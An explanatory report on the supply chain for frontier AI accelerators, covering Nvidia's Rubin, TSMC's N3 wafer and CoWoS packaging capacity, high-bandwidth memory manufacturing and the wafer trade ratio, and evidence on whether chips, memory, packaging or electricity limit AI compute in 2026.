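# Compute supply chains for frontier AI: EUV lithography, memory shortages and new chip factories

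## What an AI chip is made of, and who makes each part

The computers that train and run large AI models do most of their computation on accelerators, chip packages built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Each package consists mainly of logic dies, rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the dies and holds the numbers they work on. A separate manufacturing step, called advanced packaging, joins the two.

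Very few companies can make the parts of an AI chip or package them together. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the logic dies and does most of the packaging. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the memory. All four buy their most advanced printing machines from ASML of the Netherlands, the only company that makes them. Nvidia and the other best-known AI hardware companies design chips but own no chip factories, so the supply of AI computing power depends on how much these manufacturers can produce.

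### One accelerator: Nvidia's Rubin

Rubin is Nvidia's newest accelerator. The Vera Rubin platform, which pairs Rubin accelerators with Nvidia's Vera processors, generated $20 billion in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Each Rubin contains two logic dies, with 336 billion transistors (microscopic switches) between them, and 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory in volume use. Nvidia gives its peak speed as 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion operations a second, on four-bit numbers.

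AI chips need both fast arithmetic and high memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that move between memory and logic. Nvidia first advertised 22 terabytes per second for Rubin but later lowered the figure, as Amir (2026) reported at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The new figure is 19.2 terabytes per second, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

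A rough calculation shows why bandwidth matters so much. A language model is a long list of numbers, its weights, and it writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the weights from memory again. At 19.2 terabytes per second, Rubin needs 15 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. If a model's weights fill that memory at four bits each, the model has 576 billion weights. If it uses all of them for every token, at about two operations per weight, one token takes about 1.2 trillion operations. The logic dies could do roughly 650 times as many in those 15 milliseconds.

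Operators close much of this gap by serving many users together, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. But each conversation also has its own working data in memory, which the chip must read too. Nvidia describes the writing phase as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound". Arithmetic is more often the limit in training and in reading a long prompt, because the chip handles many tokens for each pass over the weights. Memory capacity matters as well as speed, because it determines how large a model and how many conversations fit on the chip.

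### From blank wafer to logic die

Engineers first write down what the chip should do, then turn that into an abstract model of the circuit and use specialised software to translate the model into a physical blueprint. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes this process in detail. Nvidia then sends the blueprint to TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips for other companies. Chip factories are called fabs. Their machines stand in a cleanroom, where the air is heavily filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a die.

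Chips are made on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. To form each layer, a lithography machine projects an image of the circuit onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines then remove or add material according to that image. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above them. It uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, for the finest layers, and the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, mostly at 193 nanometres, for the rest.

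A standard lithography machine can expose a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, which limits a die to 858 square millimetres. The dies in Nvidia's Rubin GPU are close to that limit, at around 800 square millimetres each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). A single die twice that size would exceed the limit, so Nvidia places two side by side and links them.

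Nvidia's Rubin GPU uses the N3P process node, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. A process node is a generation of manufacturing methods, and N3P belongs to TSMC's "3-nanometre" family. A smaller number is meant to indicate denser or more efficient transistors, but no part of the chip has to measure three nanometres. Nvidia's two previous generations, Hopper and Blackwell, used variants of the older 5-nanometre family.

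Yield is the fraction of dies that pass testing. It falls as dies get larger, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip production from company accounts and analysts' figures, assumes yields of 50 to 85% at advanced nodes in its *Methodology*. By simple geometry, about 60 dies of Rubin's size fit on a wafer, so one wafer gives perhaps 30 to 50 good dies, enough for 15 to 25 accelerators. At Epoch AI's middle estimate of $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, the logic in one Rubin costs about $1,000.

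### Memory, packaging and the rack

The memory is made in different fabs from the processor, usually in a different country. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM, the main working memory of ordinary computers, which stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. Memory makers produce DRAM dies on their own wafers, then stack the dies and run vertical wires through the stack. Each Rubin carries eight stacks of twelve DRAM dies, for a total of 96 dies that hold three gigabytes each.

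Packaging connects the logic dies to the memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that contains only wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The interposer then goes onto a substrate, a base that connects the package to a circuit board. Separate suppliers make the substrates, and Nvidia (2026) announced agreements in November with two of them, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, for additional capacity. Packaging failures are expensive because the logic dies and memory in a failed package are lost too. Epoch AI puts the yield of the older version, CoWoS-S, at 95 to 99%, and that of the more complex CoWoS-L, which Nvidia adopted for Blackwell, somewhat lower.

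Memory costs more than everything else in the package combined. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spent $52.1 billion on accelerator components in 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for $31.5 billion of that, packaging for $8.3 billion and logic for $7.0 billion. The rest went to boards, power parts and similar components.

Server makers then build the finished accelerators into racks. ASUS's version is liquid-cooled and holds 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 Vera processors, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026). Nvidia said on 1 December 2026 that shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month. 박 (2026) calculates in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that this amounts to 72,000 accelerators and 576,000 stacks of HBM4 a month. At the data centre the racks still need power, cooling and network connections. Nvidia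 and Foxconn plan to sell a container with seven racks and their cooling installed. Nvidia says this shortens installation from about six months to as little as 14 days if the site is ready.

### The makers and their shares

TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. Counterpoint Research (2026) puts it at 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, across old and new nodes. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects 44% for the year under the research firm IDC's wider definition, which also includes non-memory companies that make their own chips. Neither figure is specific to the nodes that AI uses. For those, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity at 5 nanometres and below, with a range of 85 to 95%. It bases this on analysts' estimates, some of which may include 7-nanometre capacity.

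TSMC's leading-edge rivals, Samsung and Intel, both had "2-nanometre" chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) did not expect TSMC's first until the third quarter. Being early has not won Samsung much business so far. Its foundry share fell from 6.9% to 6.4% between the second and third quarters, and Counterpoint Research considers better yield on Samsung's 2-nanometre process the key to winning more orders. Intel mostly makes its own processors and is not among the foundries Counterpoint Research lists.

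The ranking of the memory makers is less settled. SK hynix's share of the HBM market fell from 64% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, as reported by 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein inferred both figures from the export statistics of Korean provinces, which are much weaker evidence than a company's own accounts.

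The market for all types of DRAM is far larger, at more than $192 billion in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The shares for that quarter are from the market researcher TrendForce, as reported by 박 (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. China's CXMT had 10% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter but does not appear in Counterpoint Research's HBM ranking.

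| Product | Makers and shares | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML 100% | Only maker |
| Logic wafers, 5 nm and below | TSMC about 90% | Capacity; Epoch AI |
| Foundry work, all nodes | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6.4%, SMIC 5% | Revenue, Q3 2026; Counterpoint Research |
| HBM | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Revenue, Q2 2026; Counterpoint Research |
| DRAM, all kinds | Samsung 37.8%, SK hynix 28.7%, Micron 20.6% | Revenue, Q3 2026; 박 |
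| Packaging of high-end accelerators | TSMC, nearly all | Epoch AI |

### How long production takes

Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator's logic dies are made about 16 weeks before it ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. The HBM has to be there when packaging begins. For a Rubin that ships in mid-December, TSMC therefore makes the logic dies on its 3-nanometre lines around late August and packages them around mid-October.

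Epoch AI's publications all use the same 8 weeks, but their figures for logic differ. Its *Methodology* uses 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, counted from the day the finished wafer leaves the fab. Its *FAQ* uses 12. These are typical durations from industry sources, and the true ones vary by chip and by quarter. They apply to chips made on existing production lines, and building a new line takes far longer.

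### Units, and the difference between stock and flow

The industry measures fab capacity in wafers per month. Zeng reports TSMC targets of 165,000 a month for 3-nanometre logic and 125,000 for CoWoS, whose wafers carry interposers. The two numbers are not comparable because a wafer yields different quantities of each product. Converting wafers into accelerators requires the die size and the yield. At 15 to 25 Rubins per logic wafer, making 72,000 Rubins a month takes 3,000 to 5,000 wafers, or 2 to 3% of the 3-nanometre target.

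Buyers of computing power tend to measure it in gigawatts instead. A gigawatt of AI capacity means enough accelerators and servers to draw one gigawatt, not counting cooling and power losses. The number of chips per gigawatt changes with each generation. Nvidia's figures for a 100-megawatt Rubin site, reproduced in ServeTheHome (2026), include 11 petabytes of HBM4. This implies nearly 40,000 accelerators, or close to 400,000 per gigawatt. But Nvidia assumes the site uses its power-management system, which it says fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same power supply. Without that gain, the number would be nearer 280,000 per gigawatt. The 100 megawatts also seem to cover the whole site, including cooling. On these figures, 1,000 racks a month amount to between two and three gigawatts a year.

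Newer chips do more computing per watt, so gigawatts measure electricity use but not computing power. To add up chips of different generations, analysts use the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The conversion depends on which feature of the chips is compared. A Rubin chip equals about 25 H100s in peak arithmetic speed when each chip uses the shortest number format it supports, partly because Rubin's numbers are half as long. It equals about six H100s in memory bandwidth and fewer than four in memory capacity. Totals in H100-equivalents normally refer to arithmetic, so they are a poor guide to memory.

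All these units can describe either a stock or a flow. The stock is the computing power installed and running at a given moment, which AI developers can use to train and run models. The flow is the computing power that factories add in a year. Sales databases such as the one in Epoch AI's *AI chips* record the flow, and the stock is the sum of past flows minus the chips that have failed or been retired.

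Limited factory capacity caps how many chips can be delivered each year, but the total stock keeps growing. If deliveries double each year, from one unit to two, four and eight, and all chips stay in use, the stock after four years is 15 units, more than half of them delivered in the last year. If deliveries then stay at eight a year, the stock grows by 53% in the fifth year, instead of the 107% that continued doubling would have given, and by 35% in the sixth.

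## How to tell which input limits chip production

An accelerator needs logic dies, memory and packaging, and a shortage of any one can limit the number of finished chips. The binding constraint at a given moment is the only input whose increase would, by itself, raise output. It has changed since 2024, and analysts disagree about which input it is now.

### The minimum rule

Each accelerator design uses its parts in fixed proportions. A Rubin with seven memory stacks is incomplete, and a ninth stack has nowhere to go. To find the possible output, divide the supply of each input (S) by the amount that one accelerator needs (a). The smallest result is the limit:

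output = min(S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, S₃/a₃)

The example below uses Rubin's proportions and invented supply figures.

| Input | Needed per accelerator | Monthly supply | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2 | 200,000 | 100,000 accelerators |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 640,000 | 80,000 accelerators |
| Packaging slots | 1 | 60,000 | 60,000 accelerators |

Packaging limits output to 60,000 chips a month. If the packaging company doubles its capacity to 120,000, output rises by only a third, to 80,000, because there isn't enough memory for more. If the memory makers double their output too, the total reaches 100,000, which uses all the logic dies. Doubling the original output takes twice the packaging, 50% more memory and 20% more logic dies.

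Two inputs can also limit production at the same time. If there were enough packaging for exactly 80,000 accelerators and enough memory for the same number, adding more of only one would not increase output. This matters in practice because suppliers try to match their expansion plans to each other's.

The rule also explains why buyers will pay so much for a scarce part. A company that lacks only a packaging slot gains a whole accelerator by getting one. It can therefore afford to pay nearly the accelerator's full value for the slot, whatever the slot costs to provide.

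### Signs of a binding constraint, and how they mislead

A factory can run at full capacity without limiting AI chip production. If a full logic fab makes mostly phone processors, an AI company can outbid phone makers for some of their wafers. The fab's capacity limits the total number of chips, but AI companies can still increase their share.

An input's high cost is also a poor guide to whether it limits production. Epoch AI estimates that HBM grew from about half of accelerator component costs at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. Its share rose partly because newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the older H200. HBM could therefore be the most expensive part of an accelerator even if it were plentiful.

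A sudden rise in price is better evidence of scarcity, but only if the seller charges as much as the market will bear. TSMC charges less than that. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC's gross margin was 67.7%, compared with the 86% he cited for a memory company. A memory shortage can therefore be seen in prices, while a shortage of TSMC's wafers can be seen mainly in which customers get them and which have to wait.

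An input that takes years to expand can still be plentiful today, so slow expansion doesn't show that an input is the current limit. It determines how long a shortage lasts once it has begun. Packaging is among the quicker inputs to expand, yet it was the first to limit AI chip production.

Two more useful pieces of evidence are the share of an input that already goes to AI and whether AI companies can get more by outbidding other buyers. The share limits how much they can gain by outbidding. If 12% of a product goes to AI, AI companies could in principle increase their supply about eightfold without any new factory. If 90% does, outbidding every other customer would get them only 11% more.

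### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

Epoch AI estimated these shares for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips. It started with the number of chips each company sold, which it mostly inferred from revenue and average prices. For Nvidia and AMD, it added the chips and parts they held in stock. It then used die sizes, yields and memory capacities to calculate how many wafers and how much packaging and HBM these chips required.

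It compared the results with an estimated world supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres, 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers, and $31.6 billion of HBM. These totals cover the months when factories made parts for the chips of 2025, which for logic were roughly September 2024 to August 2025.

Companies publish few of the necessary figures, so Epoch AI gave each uncertain figure a range and a most likely value. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value from every range and calculating the shares. The published estimate is the median of the results, with an interval that contains 90% of them.

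The four designers took over 90% of both HBM and CoWoS supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year. The gap is so wide that errors in yield or price estimates are unlikely to explain it. Epoch AI also leaves out Google's and Amazon's stocks of parts, so it probably underestimates what they used.

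The HBM figure, however, is weaker evidence of a shortage than the CoWoS figure. Epoch AI measures CoWoS supply by what the packaging lines could produce, so AI's share falls when lines stand idle. But it measures HBM supply by the value of the market. Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, so AI's share would be close to 100% whether or not memory was scarce, and other evidence is needed to show a shortage.

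### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the first of the three to run short. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, according to Epoch AI. TSMC then expanded quickly. CoWoS capacity was 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later, and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates that Epoch AI uses. The four designers' share fell to 80–85%, so the lines had some spare capacity.

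Memory supply tightened as packaging supply eased. The four designers' share of HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and kept rising until they took nearly all of it in the second half of the year. Some of the jump came from export controls rather than scarcity. Chinese companies had been large buyers, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated seven million stacks in December 2024, just before new American controls closed that market and left more memory for the American designers.

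The behavior of suppliers and customers is better evidence. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix and the EUV machines for those lines. Customers would have no reason to offer this if they could get enough memory through ordinary orders. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

### The N3 shortage of 2026

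Logic was the easiest of the three inputs to obtain in 2025 because AI companies had plenty of money to outbid phone and computer makers for it. Logic is a small part of an accelerator's cost, so even doubling the wafer price would add little to the total. Shilov reports that Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026.

That advantage shrank when most AI chips moved to the same process node. TSMC's 3-nanometre family, N3, started earning revenue in 2023, mostly from phone and computer chips. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, along with many of the processors and network chips around them. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain, describes this as a shock that TSMC did not prepare for, because its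 annual investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

SemiAnalysis projects that AI will use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Comparing the 60% with Epoch AI's 12% exaggerates the growth in AI's share, because SemiAnalysis also counts processors and network chips for AI servers, while Epoch AI counts only accelerators and measures their share across all nodes from 3 to 5 nanometres. Even so, taking every remaining N3 wafer would increase AI companies' supply by at most two-thirds if they already had 60%, and by 16% if they had 86%.

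In the model, N3 lines also run at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC can do this by speeding up its lines and moving some steps to other fabs. It cannot install more machines because it has no cleanroom space for them. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage to last at least two years.

In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says Nvidia got most of TSMC's N3 supply because it made binding orders earlier than Google and Amazon. When Google later asked for more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10% extra for 2026. Patel says he pieced this account together from supply-chain data, so the details are uncertain. But it fits with TSMC's restraint on prices, because when a supplier does not sell to the highest bidder, the date of an order can matter more than its value.

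### How the forecast has held up

Later reports agree that N3 capacity is short. In June, TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) put capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, still below demand. In *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026), Wang quotes Wei as saying that same month, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck." The latest report, DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026), says advanced capacity was still short of demand on 23 November. That claim deserves some caution because it came from a TSMC executive at a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to support confidence in the economy.

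TSMC's investments are stronger evidence of a lasting shortage than its statements. The company normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches the planned level, but it is now building more N3 fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan and converting 5-nanometre machines to N3. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that in October it added another fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, which should start production in the first half of 2028. TSMC would have little reason to do this if it expected the shortage to pass within a year.

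The 60% figure is harder to check because TSMC does not publish AI's share of N3, but its revenue has shifted in that direction. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 55% of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while phones fell from 32% to 21%. These figures come from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and from the October call as transcribed by 张 in *台积电法说会*. In dollars, computing revenue grew by about 70% and phone revenue fell by about 9%. AI companies outbidding phone makers may not explain the whole shift, because the computing category also includes ordinary processors and expensive memory has weakened demand for phones.

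The forecast was less accurate about packaging. In March, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing, with N3 wafers as the main limit. In July, Wei told investors that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He added that extra packaging from competitors would help TSMC sell more wafers. That could only be true if some customers had, or could get, wafers that nobody could package. Wei knows the state of his own packaging lines better than any outside analyst, though he was answering a question about a rival's product and may have wanted to sound relaxed about it.

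In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) also reported shortages of both wafers and packaging. Chiam and colleagues suggest that the two shortages might occur together because TSMC plans CoWoS around its N3 capacity, as it has no use for packaging lines without wafers to fill them. They also expect that any company that obtains more N3 wafers will quickly have to look for more HBM, so memory may soon be short too. Most likely, wafers, packaging and memory are all close to their limits in 2026, and the one that limits production varies by customer and by quarter.

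### Whether electricity is the real limit

Some people in the industry think data centres and their power supply are the tighter constraint. Electricity at the data centre limits how many accelerators can run, not how many TSMC can make. By the same minimum rule, the computing capacity that goes into service is the smaller of what the delivered chips could provide and what the available electricity could support. If electricity were the limit for long enough, buyers would order fewer chips.

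Epoch AI's study covers only the parts of the chip, so it could not have detected a shortage of power or data centres. SemiAnalysis counts power among the earlier bottlenecks, and Patel says the bottleneck switched back from power and data centres to chips in 2026. He also says that data centre delays have kept several cloud companies from delivering all the capacity they promised. According to the headline of DIGITIMES's *台積電魏哲家打包票「不亂漲價」 AI瓶頸首重電力與半導體產能* (2026), Wei named electricity and chip capacity as AI's main bottlenecks.

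In a short newsletter item, *TSMC's record October*, Sean (2026) points out that chipmakers get paid when they ship, while cloud companies earn nothing until a data centre has power. This delay is real, but it differs from a shortage of power. Once deliveries are steady, a three-month wait makes each chip start work three months late but doesn't reduce the number that start each month. In a power shortage, the number of unused chips would keep growing.

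Wei says he has checked whether unused chips are piling up. In January he told investors that he had asked cloud companies about power. They told him that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". By July TSMC was checking the progress of data centres to make sure its chips would not sit in storage. In October it reported that its teams had inspected construction and power supply at American sites, with good results.

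None of these sources is neutral. Cloud companies that want more wafers have an incentive to tell TSMC that wafers are the bottleneck, and TSMC wants investors to believe that demand will last. Wei is aware of the customers' incentive and said in July that he believes each customer's forecast, but that the forecasts added together are not true.

The rental price of older chips also doesn't show whether chips or electricity is the limit. Patel has seen AI companies sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, although the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. This shows that working computing power is scarce, but a shortage of either chips or electricity would raise the price of H100s that are already installed and powered.

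Patel says Google has to install many Nvidia GPUs because it cannot get enough of its own TPUs to fill its data centres. If so, Google has more buildings and power than its TPUs can use. Together with the shortages TSMC reports, this makes chips a more likely overall limit than power in 2026, although individual sites may well be waiting for power.

### Why the chip shortage may last longer than earlier ones

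Sceptics can argue that forecasts that assume a fixed limit will keep being wrong, because earlier bottlenecks did not last and high prices and long queues push buyers to find alternatives. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025. Nvidia has sent packaging work to Amkor, and in November it announced more capacity there and at SPIL, another packaging company. Google and Amazon have started to use Intel's packaging method, EMIB, for some of their chips. Wei's remarks in July weaken the argument a little, since they suggest that packaging became scarce again after this expansion.

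Patel replies that the earlier shortages involved things companies can build quickly. A data centre takes less than a year to build, and Amazon has built some in eight months. A chip fab takes two to three years, and its machines also have long delivery times. Switching to another foundry is also slow. Wei says it takes about five years to learn a new manufacturer's technology, design a product for it and reach high volume. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but chip designers have to adapt their designs to each foundry's process.

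Patel also argues that AI can no longer take much capacity from phones and computers. That is overstated for 2026, when about 40% of N3 wafers still go to other products in his own firm's model. It is more accurate for 2027, when that share falls to 14%.

The N3 shortage could ease as TSMC's new N3 fabs come online. TSMC expects them to begin production between the first half of 2027 and 2028, but a new fab takes time to reach full output. Patel expects the supply of EUV machines to become the limit next, by 2028 or 2029. Nvidia is also preparing for shortages of simpler parts, such as substrates. Its agreement with Kinsus would raise its reserved substrate capacity to more than 3.5 times the current level, but the additional capacity is not due until the third quarter of 2028.

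## Why high-bandwidth memory uses so much of the world's DRAM capacity

TrendForce estimates in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will take about 22% of the three largest makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but supply only about 9% of DRAM bits. It expects those shares to reach 30% and 13% a year later. A wafer of HBM therefore provides roughly a third as many usable bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. AI companies accept this because ordinary DRAM cannot supply data to an accelerator fast enough.

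### The DRAM cell and why it is hard to shrink

The capacitor in a DRAM cell holds charge for a 1 and none for a 0. A transistor connects the capacitor to a bit line, a wire that hundreds of cells share. To read the cell, the chip sets the bit line to half the supply voltage and then switches the transistor on. Charge flows between the capacitor and the line, which moves the line's voltage slightly up or down. A sense amplifier at the end of the line detects the direction and writes the full value back into the cell. The charge also leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every cell many times a second.

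The strength of the signal depends on the supply voltage (V), the capacitance of the cell (Cs) and that of the bit line (Cb):

voltage change = V/2 × Cs/(Cs + Cb)

At 1.1 volts, reading a cell changes the bit line's voltage by about 0.09 volts if the line has five times the cell's capacitance. Halving the cell's capacitance cuts the change to 0.05 volts, which is harder to tell from noise. The capacitor therefore has to keep most of its capacitance while the rest of the cell shrinks. Makers have managed this by building it taller and narrower, but billions of deep, narrow holes are difficult to etch evenly. Sense amplifiers are hard to shrink too, because smaller transistors differ more from one another, which can hide a weak signal.

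DRAM density has barely increased since makers reached the 10-nanometre class of nodes, because of problems with capacitors and sense amplifiers, according to SegmentFault's summary of SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*. Micron's 1-gamma, the newest node, is an exception. It uses EUV lithography and fits 30% more bits into the same area than the node before it, according to Dafinchi's summary *MU (2025 - Q3)*. Even at that rate, density takes nearly three generations to double. Makers are working on more compact cells and, eventually, cells in several layers. Until those arrive, a large increase in bits requires more wafers.

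### Building a stack

HBM begins as DRAM wafers with space reserved for the vertical wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs). *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes the steps that follow. The manufacturer etches holes into the silicon, fills them with metal and adds tiny metal bumps to the front of the wafer. It then attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds down the back until the vias appear, and adds bumps there too. The extra machines needed for these steps are the main obstacle to converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM, so the industry now often measures HBM capacity by the number of wafers a fab can fit with vias.

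The dies have to be extremely thin, so they warp and break easily. A new wafer is 775 micrometres thick, but through HBM3E a finished stack had to fit within 720. The industry standard for later stacks allows 775, which matches the height of the logic die beside them. A stack of twelve DRAM dies on a base die has thirteen layers, so each layer and the gap above it get less than 60 micrometres on average. The top die needs no vias but has to be thicker than the rest to survive handling, which leaves even less room for the others.

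The next step is bonding. The vias are about 40 micrometres apart, and the bonding machine has to place each die to within a few micrometres. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies, then press and heat each die in turn. SK hynix instead melts the solder bumps in many stacks at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Its method is faster and the compound carries heat away better than the film, but pressing helps keep thin dies flat.

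One Korean company, Hanmi, had a near-monopoly on these bonding machines in 2025. When SK hynix ordered some from a rival, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's fabs. Patel and colleagues estimate that production could have stopped within weeks or months. SK hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers came back.

The base die at the bottom connects the stack to the processor. According to *DL-PIM* (2025), it contains the interface circuits, a central area where the vias connect, and test circuits. Each DRAM die connects to only some of the stack's data lines, but the dies work in parallel, so together they can use all the lines at once.

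Until HBM3E, makers produced the base die with a DRAM process. For HBM4 they can use a logic process, which allows faster and more complex circuits, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). HBM therefore now uses some logic capacity as well. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* that HBM4 base dies took an estimated 50 to 60% of Samsung's 4-nanometre foundry capacity in August. Micron makes its base dies in its own fabs.

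A better base die could also free up some logic silicon. Processors now carry the memory controller, the circuit that schedules reads and writes. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (2026) simulated moving the controller's functions to the base die and replacing the wide interface with a faster, narrower link. In the simulations, this freed 16.85 square millimetres of the processor per stack without reducing bandwidth, though each access took slightly longer. For a chip with eight stacks, like Nvidia's Rubin, the area freed would be about 135 square millimetres, or 8% of its logic silicon.

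Manufacturers test the dies before stacking them, because one bad die can ruin a stack of twelve, and they test the finished stack again. Some faults appear only in use, and Patel and colleagues report that HBM is the most common cause of GPU failures in data centres.

### The wafer trade ratio

The wafer trade ratio is the number of bits of ordinary DRAM that a maker gives up to produce one bit of HBM from the same wafer capacity. Micron put it at about three for HBM3E against DDR5, the current standard for ordinary computer memory, in Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024). Micron's figure assumes that both products use the same process node. The ratio is the product of two factors:

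trade ratio = (DDR density / HBM density) × (DDR yield / HBM yield)

According to Patel and colleagues, SK hynix's DDR4 holds 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and its HBM3 holds 0.16, so HBM3 needs 1.85 times as much area per bit (the density factor). The vias take up part of this extra area. Many of them carry power rather than data, and SK hynix increased their number almost sixfold in HBM3E so that enough power would reach the upper dies.

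The rest of the area goes to circuits for speed. A DRAM die contains banks, which are blocks of cells that can work at the same time. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, compared with 32 on a DDR5 die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*, which covers a Micron lecture from August 2026. Running so many banks in parallel requires many more data paths and power lines.

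Stacking lowers the yield because every bond has to work. If each bond succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, a stack with n bonds succeeds with probability pⁿ. A stack of twelve DRAM dies on a base die has twelve bonds.

| Yield per bond | 8 DRAM dies | 12 DRAM dies | 16 DRAM dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |

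Real stacks probably have lower yields than this as they get taller. A slight tilt that is harmless after four layers can be too large after twelve, so failures are not independent. Yield also falls when tests miss bad dies. If 1% of the dies that pass are faulty, the yield of a twelve-die stack falls from 89% to about 79%.

Stacking losses of 11% multiply the trade ratio by about 1.13. Multiplying this by the density factor of 1.85 gives 2.1, well below Micron's figure of three. The remaining factor of about 1.4 must come from lower yields before stacking, a wider density gap in newer products, or both. Patel and colleagues think yield is a bigger problem in making the dies than in stacking them, partly because the vias have to deliver enough power to every layer. Makers rarely publish their yields, so outsiders cannot confidently say how much each cause contributes.

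### Three to one, or four to one?

Newer generations should raise the ratio. HBM4 has twice as many data lines as HBM3E, which makes the die larger. TrendForce (2025) also expects the yield of the vias to become a critical problem at 12 and 16 layers. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues put the ratio at roughly three and wrote that it could approach four with HBM4 and go higher with its successor, HBM4E. They added that Nvidia wanted about 11 gigabits per second from each data line, a speed that memory makers struggled to reach at acceptable yields.

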